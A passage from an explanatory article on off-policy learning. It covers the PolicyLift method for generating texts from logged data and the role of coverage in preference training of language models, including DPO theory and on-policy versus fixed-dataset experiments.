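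The result on headlines is harder to interpret. PolicyLift did much better with the overlap penalties than without them, but random codes did almost as well. The difference between 0.048 and 0.040 is within the margin of error. Random codes should contain no useful information about the headlines, so much of the improvement may not come from the learned codes.

Another test on numerical data shows why the old system should generate the actions. The value depended heavily on the exact action within each code, and every version of the policy chose the best code. Sampling actions from the old system raised the value by 0.62, while using a separately trained generator lowered it by 2.17 because it produced actions unlike those the old system used in the same context.

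PolicyLift gains little when the old system is nearly deterministic. In the most severe numerical test, the old system took the best kind of action only 1.25 per cent of the time. Always taking that kind of action would have raised the value by 0.395, but its frequency fell below the threshold, so even a learner that knew the true codes could gain at most 0.044. PolicyLift gained 0.030, which is less than the average error of 0.049 in its estimate of its own policy's value.

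The method can produce only texts that the old system would write. It needs continued access to that system, and it does not search for the best text within a code. It also assumes unconfoundedness, so its results could be biased if an editor had saved question headlines for stories with striking photographs and the records left out the photographs. Schweisthal and colleagues have not yet tested it on live users.

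### Coverage during training

Researchers who train language models on preferences usually call overlap "coverage". Much of their work concerns direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which needs no separate reward model. DPO trains the language model to raise the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the model's starting version. Pan and colleagues prove that if a good answer never appears in the comparisons, a step of DPO leaves its probability unchanged. This cannot hold exactly in a real language model, because answers share parameters and training on one affects others. The missing answer's probability can therefore change, but no comparison determines whether it rises or falls.

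*Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) measures how well an old policy covers a new one by averaging the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old one's over the new policy's answers. This equals the average squared ratio over the old policy's answers, so dividing the number of old answers by it gives their effective sample size. Suppose the old model wrote a certain kind of answer 1 per cent of the time, the new one writes it half the time, and they otherwise write alike. The average is then about 25, so 10,000 old answers have an effective sample size of about 400.

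Theory suggests that DPO needs more coverage than methods that generate new answers during training. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes a theorem by Song and colleagues that learning from a fixed dataset requires coverage of all possible answers, while online reinforcement learning requires only partial coverage. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) advises against using DPO when the comparisons cover the possible answers poorly. Even full coverage does not guarantee that DPO learns the right preference. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three answers and unlimited data in which DPO learns either the right preference or the opposite one, depending on how often each pair appears.

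The strongest recent result combines a theorem with an experiment. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, compare DPO on a fixed dataset with DPO in rounds, where the current model writes new answers for each round of comparisons. Their measure of coverage, C, also works with features. It is large if the target policy's answers vary in ways that the answers in the data hardly do. Leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, the number of comparisons needed to bring the error down to ε is

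Fixed dataset: C/ε²

New answers each round: the larger of R²/ε² and C × log(R/ε)

Here R limits how far the target can be from the starting model. With C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formulas give 100,000 comparisons in the worst case for a fixed dataset, and about 3,900 when the model writes new answers to compare. The first round gives only a rough idea of what people prefer, but it makes the model write more answers of the right kind, so the next comparisons are more informative.

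The model trained in the experiment was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. A reward model replaced human judges. The table shows how often an automated judge preferred the trained model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, after a correction for length.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 31.97% |
| Fixed dataset, three passes | 41.26% |
| New answers, after one round | 39.83% |
| New answers, after two rounds | 43.16% |
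| New answers, after three rounds | 45.44% |

Training on new answers gave a final win rate 4.2 points higher than training on the fixed dataset. In a separate test on summarising posts, the model trained on the fixed dataset stopped improving after its first pass and then got worse, while the model trained on new answers stayed ahead. These results fit the theorem, but Kim and colleagues did not measure coverage. Three rounds of new answers also provide more distinct comparisons than three passes over the same dataset, which could explain part of the difference.

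*Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) tries to widen coverage by rewarding the model for unfamiliar answers. The corrected win rate rose from 22.19 to 27.21 per cent for one small model and from 33.17 to 35.54 per cent for another. This experiment does not isolate the effect of coverage either. The reward-model experiment on helpful and harmless answers remains more direct evidence, because it varied the overlap and measured accuracy on the cases that had been missing.

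Writing new answers does not help much if the starting model almost never writes a good one. In the theorem, each round needs a number of comparisons proportional to C, so with poor initial coverage even the first round needs many. Kim and colleagues propose taking half of each round's comparisons from the current model and half from a fixed set of prompts and answers, chosen to be informative about every feature. In theory, two rounds are then enough, and the number of comparisons no longer depends on C. The developer would have to know the relevant features and find someone to judge answers that the model would rarely write. The experiments did not test this design.
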